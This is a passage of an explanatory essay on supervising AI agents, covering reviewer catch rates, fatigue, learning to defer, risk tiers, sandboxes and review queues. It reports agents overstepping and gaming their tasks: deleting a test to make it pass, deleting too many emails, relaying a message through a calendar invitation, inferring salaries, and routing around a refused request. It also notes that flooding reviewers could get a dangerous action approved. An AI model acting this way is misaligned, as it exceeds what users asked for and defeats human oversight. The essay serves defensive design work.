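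The rates are shares of flagged sessions, so they also depend on how many sessions the safety system flags in each mode. Suppose both modes have the same number of sessions, and 24 sessions in each involve serious unrequested harm. If the system flags 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates are 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes are equally safe. This could happen if, say, attempted actions that auto mode blocked also tended to be flagged. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions were flagged in either mode, so readers can't rule this out.

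The comparison shows that manual approval lets some serious harm through. It is much weaker evidence that switching a given user to auto mode would cut that harm by more than half.

### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Approving each action is only one way to supervise an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that more experienced Claude Code users were more likely to let the agent run with full automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions.

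More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with about 10 sessions did so in 5% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with around 9% for experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving every step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That may be right for some users, but the figures could also reflect how the two approval modes work. Someone who approves each step can correct the agent by refusing an action, so they rarely need to interrupt it. Once they switch to automatic approval, they can only make the same correction by interrupting. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that the default settings make new users more likely to approve each action individually. The groups also contain different people, since only heavy users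 reach 750 sessions.

People mostly interrupt agents for reasons that have little to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions categorized by Claude, people most often wanted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or found the agent slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Other common reasons were that they already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but stopping a dangerous action isn't listed as a separate reason.

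The Decoder emphasises that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting. This figure has the same weakness as the 97% approval rate, because nobody knows how many of those turns needed an interruption.

Human involvement is also lower on harder tasks. In agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both numbers are probably too high, since the model that classified the actions sometimes mislabeled them as involving a person.

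### What programmers report

Independent researchers have reached broadly similar conclusions about attention, mostly with smaller samples. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a subsequent survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and about a fifth said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time, which people may be reluctant to admit. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

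About three quarters of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If this is true, people should catch an obviously destructive command on their own machine more often than their general habits suggest. But the volunteers were describing their own behaviour, and nobody checked their answers against logs.

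Salerno and colleagues also heard from a programmer who refused several of an agent's requests, after which the agent stopped asking and took a different approach. The programmer couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. A reviewer may therefore reject a dangerous action and still leave the agent able to reach the same result another way.

### Independent experiments

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Every request described the action in plain language.

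The 34 participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach, more than four times the catch rate of Anthropic's testers. They also refused 5.9% of the necessary actions. These two rates give a d′ of about 1.8, half that of the hypothetical reviewer in the first section. At that sensitivity, catching 90% of the overreach would mean refusing about 30% of the necessary actions. The calculation pools different people and actions, and participants objected to some actions much more than others. They approved an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time but a public post about the user's travels only 21% of the time.

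Another group saw only ten requests, because a model had already allowed eight necessary actions. Seven of the ten were overreach, so precision was 70%, far above anything in the first section's example, but participants still blocked only 53.9% of the overreach. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved about two thirds of the overreaching requests they received, including 24 of the 56 for actions that the same participant had earlier said the assistant should never take. Overall, this group blocked about 40% of overreach.

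Yan registered the main analysis in advance, and the weak result for self-written rules held up among participants assigned fully at random. Nobody saw more than 18 prompts, so the study doesn't test whether fewer would help a tired reviewer. It does suggest that people will approve many questionable actions even when the requests are few and clearly worded and most deserve a refusal. But the stakes were imaginary, and participants took about eight seconds per decision when every action needed their approval.

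Programmers reviewing finished code did no better. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each used a coding agent to complete six short Python tasks. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the tasks where they failed to do so, they rated their confidence that the solution was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5.

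Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The differences by programming skill fit Bainbridge's worry about people who supervise work they can no longer do themselves, though the study is too small to settle the question.

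Participants' success rate on silent defects rose from 28% to 51% after they saw the results of their first three tasks, halfway through. Practice may explain part of the increase. A visible failure may also have made people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. These numbers are small, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

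Supervision worked somewhat better in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of 22 people overseeing Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. Dark patterns are page designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a paid extra that is already selected. Participants were less likely to fall for them in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised the agent, partly because they ended tasks when the agent did something unexpected, which is safe but leaves the work undone. They also watched the agent's path so closely that they noticed less of the rest of the page, and several missed actions while switching between its written plan and the screen.

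People catch more threats when they are looking for them. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands. Across 40,000 plays, they caught about two thirds of the threats. The author concedes that several prompts were ambiguous. One command read a settings file in which some programmers store passwords for online services, so whether it was dangerous depended on the file's contents, which the prompt didn't include.

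| Study | Reviewers | What they had to catch | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | one dangerous command per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | silent defects in two of six tasks | 39% |
| Yan, approving every action | 34 people outside software | 7 unrequested actions out of 18 | 59.6% |
| scalex.dev | players of a browser game | threats among an agent's commands | about 67% |

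The tasks differ too much to rank them exactly, but the two highest rates come from settings where approving or refusing was the only task. Anthropic's test was the closest to ordinary use of a coding agent in that the testers were busy coding when a single dangerous command appeared among routine ones. Unlike ordinary users, however, they had nothing of their own to lose. None of these experiments placed dangerous prompts in programmers' own projects, where the catch rate could be well above 13.6%.

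## How many actions should be sent to a human reviewer?

Asking a person about an action is worthwhile when the harm they are likely to prevent exceeds the cost of asking. Suppose an action has probability p of causing harm, the harm would cost L, the reviewer catches a proportion r of harmful actions, and each review costs c in working time and delay. The system should escalate the action when:

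p × L × r > c

If the harm would cost $10,000 and a review costs $2, a reviewer who catches every dangerous action should see any action with more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing harm. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, the threshold rises to about 1 in 680.

If 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous, an average action falls between these two thresholds. Reviewing it would prevent $10 of expected harm with a perfect reviewer but only $1.36 with one of the testers, which is less than the $2 cost of the review. A worse reviewer should therefore get fewer requests, though an organisation that learns its reviewers are missing things may be tempted to send them more.

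The rule leaves out the cost of refusing harmless actions. Yan's participants refused 5.9% of the actions their assistant needed to take. If each wrong refusal wasted $20 of work, these refusals would add an average of about $1.18 to the cost of each review and raise the threshold by more than half.

Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, applied the same reasoning to email notifications at Microsoft Research. Their system alerts someone when the expected value of the alert exceeds the expected cost of the interruption. That value is only what the alert adds compared with sending none, since people eventually check their email anyway. For agents, this means L should include only the harm that a later check wouldn't prevent. If a programmer is going to read the finished code and can easily undo a bad edit, asking about the edit beforehand gains little.

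Horvitz and colleagues also treat an interruption as more or less disruptive depending on what the person is doing, which their system estimates from the person's calendar, keyboard activity and sounds in the office. They suggest grouping several messages into one alert, because one longer interruption can be less disruptive than several short ones. An agent could likewise group review requests that don't hold up the rest of its work.

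The hardest number to estimate is p. Distinguishing a one-in-5,000 risk from a one-in-680 risk takes thousands of similar actions with known outcomes, and few organisations will have those for any particular kind of command. The rule is therefore more useful for deciding whether to raise or lower a threshold than for setting its exact value.

### A fixed budget of attention

The rule judges each action separately, as if another $2 could always buy another review. But if a reviewer has only an hour, every review also uses up time for other reviews. The system should then rank cases by the loss averted per minute, p × L × r divided by the minutes needed, and work down the list until the hour is over. The numbers in this example are invented:

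| Action | Chance of harm | Loss | Catch rate | Minutes | Loss averted | Per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email a customer | 0.5% | $2,000 | 80% | 0.5 | $8 | $16 |
| Delete a database table | 0.2% | $100,000 | 50% | 10 | $100 | $10 |
| Run an unfamiliar script | 1% | $5,000 | 20% | 5 | $10 | $2 |

The script is the most likely to do harm, but it comes last because the reviewer would spend five minutes on it and probably still miss the problem. Showing the reviewer which files the script would change could move it up the list by raising the catch rate and shortening the review.

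Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, turned the allocation of attention into an optimisation problem. An algorithm alone decides a set of cases S, and people spend a total of B units of effort on the remaining cases T. If g(x) is the algorithm's error on case x, and f(x, k) is the human error after k units of effort, the aim is to minimise:

Σ g(x) over S + Σ f(x, k) over T, with total effort no greater than B

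They tested this on photographs of the retina, which doctors use to diagnose an eye disease caused by diabetes. Doctors had an error rate of about 5.5% and the algorithm about 4%, but dividing the images between them in the best way reduced it to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images, so doctors' time on those was wasted. Leaving those images to the algorithm let several doctors look at each of the others.

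Raghu and colleagues ranked the images by the expected human error minus the algorithm's error, and gave the algorithm those with the largest difference. An image that is hard for the algorithm may therefore still go to the algorithm if it is even harder for people.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its work, and the second 29.6%. The second probably needed less review because it was better at identifying which of its answers were wrong.

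*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) takes the review queue's capacity into account when choosing the escalation threshold. However, it does not measure reviewers' time, how deeply they review or which defects they miss, and it calls the benefit to reviewers' attention a design claim.

If a system's only response to a full queue is to raise its threshold for review, the number of dangerous actions that go unreviewed grows with the number of agents. Reid and colleagues instead recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer for each class of risk. When the load exceeds that maximum, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

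### Learning to defer

Ranking cases requires estimating how likely the machine and the person are to be right about each one. Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that trains a model both to make decisions and to choose when to hand them to a person.

Learning to defer grew out of a simpler method called the reject option. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) defines this as letting a classifier abstain for a smaller penalty than it would get for a mistake. In practice, the classifier usually abstains when its confidence is low. Suppose it keeps every case where its confidence is at least 90%. It will hand over an action at 80% confidence even if the reviewer is right about such actions only 70% of the time, and keep one at 95% confidence even if the reviewer would be right 99% of the time. Learning to defer reverses both choices because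 it compares the machine's chance of being right with the reviewer's.

Mozannar and Sontag showed how to train such a system in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). They gave a classifier one extra answer, "hand over". Each training example raises the score of the correct label, and if the expert got that example right, it also raises the score of "hand over". Once trained, the system defers whenever "hand over" has the highest score. Mozannar and Sontag proved that, in the ideal case, this training produces the best possible rule, which defers only when the classifier's expected error is higher than the expert's.

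This version counts every mistake equally, which makes it unsuitable for rare dangers. If 0.1% of actions are dangerous, a classifier that labels every action safe is right 99.9% of the time, and deferring can barely improve its accuracy. Training has to penalize a missed danger much more than a false alarm.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) adds unequal costs for different mistakes and a limit on each reviewer's workload. One model estimates the risk of each case, and another estimates the chance that a given reviewer will be right. A solver then finds the assignment with the lowest cost within the workload limits. In simulated fraud detection with nine synthetic analysts, this method reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average.

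Alves and colleagues train the two models separately because a system that learns to decide and to defer at the same time can become poor at deciding the cases it learns to defer. If the reviewers are busy or asleep, the system has to decide those cases itself.

Research on learning to defer also usually assumes that the reviewer answers at once. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies what changes when social media posts wait in a queue for human review. The system gets feedback late, and only on the posts it sends to reviewers. An agent's approval system would have the same problem, since it would get no feedback on a harmful action it allowed unless someone noticed the damage.

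### When each request tires the reviewer

The analysis so far assumes that r does not depend on how many requests a person receives. If each request makes the reviewer less accurate on later ones, a harmless request also raises the chance that the reviewer will miss a later dangerous one.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, an independent researcher, modelled this with a reviewer whose catch rate on the ℓ-th request is:

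r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before getting tired. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points per request, to 60% at the 45th request and 20% at the 65th, and stays at 20% after that.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and a scoring system ranks all 100 by risk. Suppose also that the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the actions the reviewer receives. The figures for the scoring system's performance, in the second column of the table, are invented.

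| Actions sent | Dangerous ones among them | Average catch rate | Dangerous actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 25 | 6 | 100% | 6.0 |
| Riskiest 40 | 8 | 94% | 7.5 |
| Riskiest 60 | 9 | 79% | 7.1 |
| All 100 | 10 | 56% | 5.6 |

Sending 40 of the 100 actions to the reviewer lets two dangerous ones run without review, but the reviewer catches nearly all of the other eight. A reviewer who is sent all 100 sees all ten dangerous actions but catches about two fewer than when sent 40.

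Sending 40 actions to the reviewer is better than sending all of them only if the 40 include at least six of the ten dangerous ones. If the scoring system were no better than chance, the 40 would include only four on average, and the reviewer would miss some of those.

The order of the requests matters too. If all 100 actions could wait and the reviewer took the riskiest 40 first, they would catch 7.5 dangerous actions among those and about 0.6 among the other 60. That total of 8.1 is higher than in any row of the table. In this model, an unnecessary request does harm only if it comes before a dangerous one. A reviewer can sort yesterday's log by risk, but an agent that needs permission to continue sends its requests as they come up.

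Turan ran the model on 125 actions by coding agents, using a risk score from fixed rules and a language model. He varied the share of actions sent to the reviewer and counted the dangerous actions that the system allowed or the reviewer missed.

| Capacity C | Best share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
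| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When he instead assumed a perfect reviewer and counted allowing the worst actions as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy was to escalate almost everything.

The best shares in the table are not a guide for real systems, because Turan deliberately chose difficult cases and labelled 83 of the 125 actions dangerous. With C = 25, the best policy escalates 80 actions, more than three times what the reviewer can handle while fresh. This makes sense only because most of the actions are dangerous and even the exhausted reviewer catches a fifth of them. If only 10 in 10,000 actions were dangerous, the best share would almost certainly be far smaller.

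Turan labelled the actions himself, and his labels are also open to dispute. Of the 83 "dangerous" actions, 52 are ones he thought needed approval rather than blocking, such as deploying software to a test server. A person who read such a request carefully and approved it would have done the job properly, but approval counts as a miss in the model. To see how much reviewers might disagree, Turan had a language model label the actions in cautious, pragmatic and strict compliance roles. Agreement between the roles was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model labelled 87 actions safe in the pragmatic role and only 45 in the cautious one. Nobody has measured how far human reviewers would agree on these actions.

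Turan acknowledges that the best share of actions to send to a reviewer falls below 100% because of the fatigue curve he assumed. The simulation shows what would happen if reviewers tired in this way, but is not evidence that they do. If they do, someone could cause a flood of harmless requests to get a dangerous one approved.

### Planning around fatigue

Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to an earlier system called FALCON, presented in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026). FALCON classifies images together with a simulated person. Images arrive one at a time in sessions of 100 or 200, and FALCON assigns each one to the machine or the person to label. A counter goes up by one whenever the person gets an image and stays the same otherwise.

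The person's accuracy depends on this counter. Accuracy rises during a short warm-up, then falls along an S-shaped curve towards a minimum. In one example curve for a session of 100 images, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% after five images and later declines towards 70%.

Each handover affects every later one, so FALCON can't decide about each image separately. Zhang and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different choices and learns from the rewards. It earned a point for every correct label and was penalized when the person's share of the work went outside a set range. The penalty grew until FALCON stayed within the range. FALCON can learn to save the person for difficult images and to rely on the machine once the person is tired.

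Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four methods that assume human accuracy stays constant. Each score below is a method's accuracy on a set of everyday photographs, averaged over every possible division of the work, from all human to all machine. All the methods were trained on the same fatigue curve used in the test.

| Simulated person | FALCON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | 79.6 | 78.8 |
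| Tires normally | 76.9 | 73.1 |
| Tires quickly | 72.4 | 67.4 |

FALCON's advantage was larger when the person tired faster. When the person stayed accurate, dividing the work between the person and the machine had no clear benefit over giving all of it to one of them. With normal or rapid fatigue, dividing the work was better than using either alone. This agrees with Turan's result that sending everything to a person can be worse than sending part of it, but Zhang and colleagues also assumed the fatigue that produces this result.

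The only human data in the FALCON tests is a curve from a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON still did best in a simulation that applied this decline to a person labelling slides of colon tissue. The fatigue model assumes that every case is equally tiring and that the person recovers between sessions but never during one.

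Real people's accuracy changes in different ways over a session. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) found nine people, among those who had each labelled 200 images, who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of the session. They trained a system to use a person's recent right and wrong answers and how far the session had progressed. When they replayed the real answers of three people, the system was more accurate than ordinary learning to defer by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last gain could be chance.

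Most of the benefit came from learning in advance how each person's accuracy usually changed over a session. In simulations, withholding the record of recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. The record helped more when a person departed from their usual pattern, but the system only receives answers to the cases it hands over. If it stops sending cases to a tired person, it can't detect that they have recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest sending an occasional case to check.

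They also warn that relying on the machine when the person is tired reduces human oversight just when the machine may be wrong. An organisation that can accept the delay could hold a risky action until someone is rested.

### When even a fresh reviewer misses most dangers

Turan assumes a reviewer who starts out perfect, whereas the catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell from about 17% to about 5% over a session. He admits that this assumption is optimistic, so his figures understate how many dangerous actions get through, but he maintains that escalating everything is worse than escalating less. Multiplying his whole curve by 0.17 would leave the best share of actions to escalate unchanged, because that share depends on how steeply the catch rate falls relative to where it starts.

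The table below compares the curves using the earlier example of 100 actions. The second row assumes that the radiologists' decline was steady. The third assumes that the testers' catch rate fell steadily from 17% on the first prompt to 5% on the 51st and then stayed there.

| Fatigue curve | Caught if all 100 are sent | Caught if the riskiest 40 are sent |
|---|---|---|
| Turan, C = 25 | 5.6 of 10 | 7.5 of 10 |
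| Radiologists, 1997 | 7.2 of 10 | 6.0 of 10 |
| Anthropic's testers | 0.8 of 10 | 1.0 of 10 |

Sending only the 40 actions catches more of the danger than sending all 100 under the testers' curve, but less under the radiologists'. The 40 actions contain 80% of the danger, so sending only those is better when the average catch rate over all 100 requests is less than 80% of the average over the first 40. The testers' average over all 100 is about 65% of their average over the first 40, and the radiologists' is about 95%.

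The testers are more like people who supervise coding agents, but each tester's catch rate may fall less steeply than it appears to, because the careless testers probably reached 50 prompts sooner. If each person's catch rate stayed constant, sending every action to a reviewer would catch the most, and the only reason to send fewer would be to save time and money on reviewing.

That cost matters more when reviewers are this inaccurate. If a harmful action loses $10,000 and a review costs $2, an action with a 0.2% chance of harm is worth sending to a tester at the start of a session, when the review would prevent $3.40 of expected harm. After 50 prompts, the review would prevent only $1 of expected harm, which is less than it costs.

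Whether the threshold is raised or lowered, the testers catch only about one of the ten dangerous actions. A scoring system that put all ten among the first 40 would raise the number caught only from 1.0 to 1.2. A reviewer who consistently caught 60% of the dangerous actions sent for review, about the rate of Yan's participants, would catch 4.8 with the original scoring system. Sending fewer requests may not be enough to achieve that rate, since Yan's participants did no better with ten requests than with 18.

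## How are actions sorted by risk?

The escalation rule in the previous section depends on each action's chance of causing harm and the size of the loss, but few organisations can calculate either. They can more easily check whether an action has features usually associated with danger, such as deleting something or sending it outside the company. They then assign the action to a risk tier, a class of actions that all get the same treatment.

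### Six criteria

Most of the criteria below help estimate how much damage an action could do. The user's authorisation and the system's uncertainty are more useful for estimating how likely the action is to go wrong.

A mistake that someone can undo usually does little harm beyond the time it takes to undo it. A programmer can restore a file that a coding agent edited in a version control system, which keeps every earlier version, but not a live database that the agent deleted without a backup. In an office, moving a document to the bin is reversible, but sending an email mostly isn't. Some actions can be undone only for a limited time. If the bin empties after 30 days, someone has to notice that the document is missing before then.

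Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for how much a failure can affect. Changing the settings of one small program affects the people who use it, while changing the company's login service can lock everyone out. An email to one colleague has a smaller blast radius than the same email to a list of 5,000. The blast radius of a command can also depend on whether it names one file or a whole folder, so a rule for sorting actions has to be based on the target as well as the command.

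An agent can also have permission to do something that its user never asked for. A programmer might ask an agent to make a failing test pass, and the agent might delete the test. Anthropic (2026), in a submission to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives some office examples. A user asks an agent to delete emails from last month and from a certain person, meaning only those that fit both descriptions, and the agent deletes everything that fits either. Another agent, which has no access to email, passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Both agents stay within their permissions, so a list of permitted tools would not catch either problem, and each action has to be compared with the user's request.

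An action that reaches people outside the organisation is riskier because they then control what happens next. A coding agent that publishes a package to a public registry can't make other people delete their copies, and an office agent that emails a price to a customer may have made an offer. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, requires explicit confirmation for actions that are irreversible or create a real-world commitment.

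Even reading can be risky when the data is sensitive. A coding agent does no harm by opening a project's public documentation, but it could by opening a file of passwords. Rating each document separately doesn't always work, though. Anthropic describes an agent that is barred from the personnel system but works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage, all of which it has permission to read.

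An agent can be uncertain about what the user wants or what an action will do. For example, an office agent may find two people called Maria Lopez in the address book, and a coding agent may be about to run a script it hasn't read. An agent can ask the user when it is unsure, but it won't ask if it is confidently wrong. Anthropic reports that on the most complex tasks, Claude asks for clarification in 16.4% of turns, more than twice the rate on the simplest. The company takes this as a sign that the model is at least partly aware of its uncertainty, but warns that it may not stop at the right moments.

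### From criteria to tiers

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a guideline for customers of Amazon's cloud computing business, uses three tiers. Autonomous actions are low-risk and reversible, and the agent simply takes them. Notify actions carry medium risk, and the agent takes them but an operator learns about them. Approve actions are high-risk or irreversible, and the agent has to wait for a person. (Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, have their own tiers, which the next section covers.)

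AWS does not prescribe a formula for assigning actions to tiers. As an invented example, a team could score each action 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion, with 2 the most worrying, and add up the scores. Actions that total 0 or 1 run autonomously, those that total 2 to 5 trigger a notification, and those that total 6 or more need approval. Any action that can't be undone and reaches outside the organisation needs approval whatever its total.

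| Action | Hard to undo | Blast radius | Beyond the request | Leaves the organisation | Sensitive data | Uncertain | Total | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run tests in a test copy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Autonomous |
| Draft a reply without sending it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Autonomous |
| Move a six-person meeting, as asked | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Notify |
| Rename a function in 40 files when asked to tidy one | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Notify |
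| Send a customer an invoice, as asked | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | Approve, by the fixed rule |
| Delete a live database table when asked to free up space | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 | Approve |

The system first checks the fixed rule, which doesn't apply to the database deletion because nothing leaves the organisation. It then adds points because there is no backup (2), a live service depends on the database (2), the user asked for space but didn't mention this table (1), the table contains some customer records (1), and the agent isn't sure whether any program still uses it (1). The total of 7 puts the deletion in the approve tier.

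The invoice shows why the fixed rule is needed. Its 5 points would put it in the notify tier, but notifying an operator only helps if there is still time to undo the action, and an email can't be undone once it has been sent.

Adding points is crude. An email gets points for being irreversible and again for leaving the organisation, even though it can't be recalled precisely because it has left. A deletion that would ruin the company gets the same 2 points as one that would destroy a week's work.

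Fixed rules have a different weakness, in that they recognise only known patterns. A rule against the usual delete command won't stop a Python program that deletes the same files. *AgentTrust* (2026), which describes a program that checks each action before it runs, calls such rules fast, cheap to run, easy to audit and precise about the threats they were written for. The program can allow an action, warn about it, block it or escalate it. Blocking actions that the organisation would never permit saves reviewers from having to judge them. AWS recommends an automated first pass for the same reason, so that people see mostly ambiguous cases.

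An agent shouldn't enforce its own tier. AWS recommends enforcing the tier at a gateway that every action passes through. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) likewise proposes a design that keeps an application within its limits without relying on any agent to restrain itself.

### Fewer requests to sort

The best way to handle many requests is to avoid them by running the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can work freely because its actions can't reach anything important. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for Claude Code that relies on the operating system to limit commands. Commands can change files only in the current project folder, and they can reach the internet only through a separate program that checks each site against an approved list. If a command tries to go outside these limits, the user gets a prompt.

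The sandbox needs to restrict both internet access and file access. An agent with open internet access could send out any password file it can read, and one with access to all the computer's files could find a way to escape the sandbox and get online.

Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, which would cut a session with 50 prompts to 8. If none of the removed prompts were for dangerous actions, such actions would be about six times as common among the remaining prompts, which should also help with the low-prevalence effect. But Anthropic gives no details of how it measured the reduction. It says the sandbox reduces prompts "safely", but reports no comparison of harm with and without one.

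Sandboxes leave some dangers in place. According to Anthropic's documentation, a sandboxed agent with internet access can leak any data it can read, and one that can edit a project can damage it. Claude Code's built-in sandbox also covers only typed commands, while the agent's file-editing tools run outside it. Anthropic revised its designs after failures along permitted routes out of its sandboxes, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability.

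Narrow permissions work similarly. An agent that pays suppliers doesn't need permission to pay anyone else, and an agent that answers customers' questions may need only one mailbox. In the table above, the organisation could let the agent send invoices only to addresses already on file and only for amounts that match an order. Each invoice would then carry so little risk that the organisation could reasonably exempt it from the fixed rule. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds rate limits on sensitive operations such as deletions and payments. A limit of ten deletions an hour caps the damage that can occur before someone notices, although it doesn't make any individual deletion safer.

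Some approval requests exist only to protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. A system can track which data came from untrusted sources and stop that data from influencing sensitive actions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) argues that such checks can replace human approval for security purposes, but not in general. They can't show whether the user would want to make a payment, even when they show that a stranger's email didn't cause it.

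Making an action reversible can move it to a lower risk tier, which is different from just removing the approval request. If an email system holds each message for ten minutes before sending it, someone can still cancel the message, so a notification may be enough. Google Cloud has suggested grouping an agent's actions so that people can reverse them together, which helps when a mistake consists of thirty related edits. Undo can't recall data that an outsider has already copied.

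Finally, a person can approve a plan instead of each step. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads the code and asks questions but changes nothing until the user has seen a plan. One decision could then replace fifty. Anthropic argues that this puts people's attention where it is most useful, but reports no measured reduction in prompts. It also acknowledges that people must be able to read the whole plan, which gets harder as tasks get longer. Users reject plans far more often than individual commands. But a plan step such as "update the customer records" can describe a good command or a disastrous one, so approving a plan is safer if the agent still has to ask before doing anything the plan didn't mention.

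### Running the queue

Actions that still need approval go into the review queue. The previous section ranked cases by the loss a reviewer could avert per minute. Reviewing the highest-ranked cases first reduces the expected loss, but reviewers still have the same amount of time, so the other cases wait longer.

The reviewer in the earlier queue model needs two minutes per case on average and receives 29 cases an hour. In this example, 20 of those cases are high priority, and the reviewer always takes these first but finishes any case already under way.

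| Cases | Arriving per hour | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| High priority | 20 | about 8 minutes |
| Low priority | 9 | nearly 3 hours |
| All | 29 | 1 hour |

If 24 high-priority and 12 low-priority cases arrive every hour and the reviewer can handle 30, the high-priority cases still move quickly, but the low-priority backlog grows by 6 an hour. A case at the bottom of the backlog may wait forever, which computer scientists call starvation. Meanwhile, the agent that sent the request is stuck, and its user has a good reason to switch off the check.

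To keep low-priority cases from waiting indefinitely, a team can raise a case's priority the longer it waits, or reserve some capacity for them, for example by taking every fifth case from the bottom of the queue. Both methods delay some riskier cases, so the team still needs enough reviewers.

Grouping duplicate requests saves time. If 40 agents ask to install the same version of the same package, a reviewer can settle all 40 requests with one decision, saving 78 minutes at two minutes each, though a wrong decision is also repeated 40 times. The system has to compare the whole action, including its target, because "delete the old folder" can be harmless on one machine but cause serious damage on another.

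Every approval request needs a deadline and a rule for what happens when nobody answers. AWS warns that agents can stall indefinitely without these, and recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default. It also recommends monitoring the length of the queue. The safe default is usually to refuse, but if an agent asks to shut down a server that is leaking customer data, refusing lets the leak continue. Approving by default is usually worse, because anyone who could flood the queue could then get an action approved by waiting.

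AWS also recommends that each request include a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and a history of what the agent has done. This could help a reviewer decide faster, but a persuasive explanation from the agent makes automation bias more likely.

### Wikipedia's shared queue

Wikipedia has used software to sort large numbers of edits for more than a decade. Almost anyone can edit an article, most edits appear immediately, and volunteers check the list of recent changes for damage. On the English-language site, a program called ClueBot NG automatically undoes the most obvious vandalism. In 2015 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, introduced ORES, a service that gave each edit two scores. One estimated how likely the edit was to be damaging, and the other how likely the editor was to have meant well. Volunteers could filter recent changes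 by these scores or highlight edits above a threshold. The good-faith score helped them respond differently to a vandal and a clumsy newcomer.

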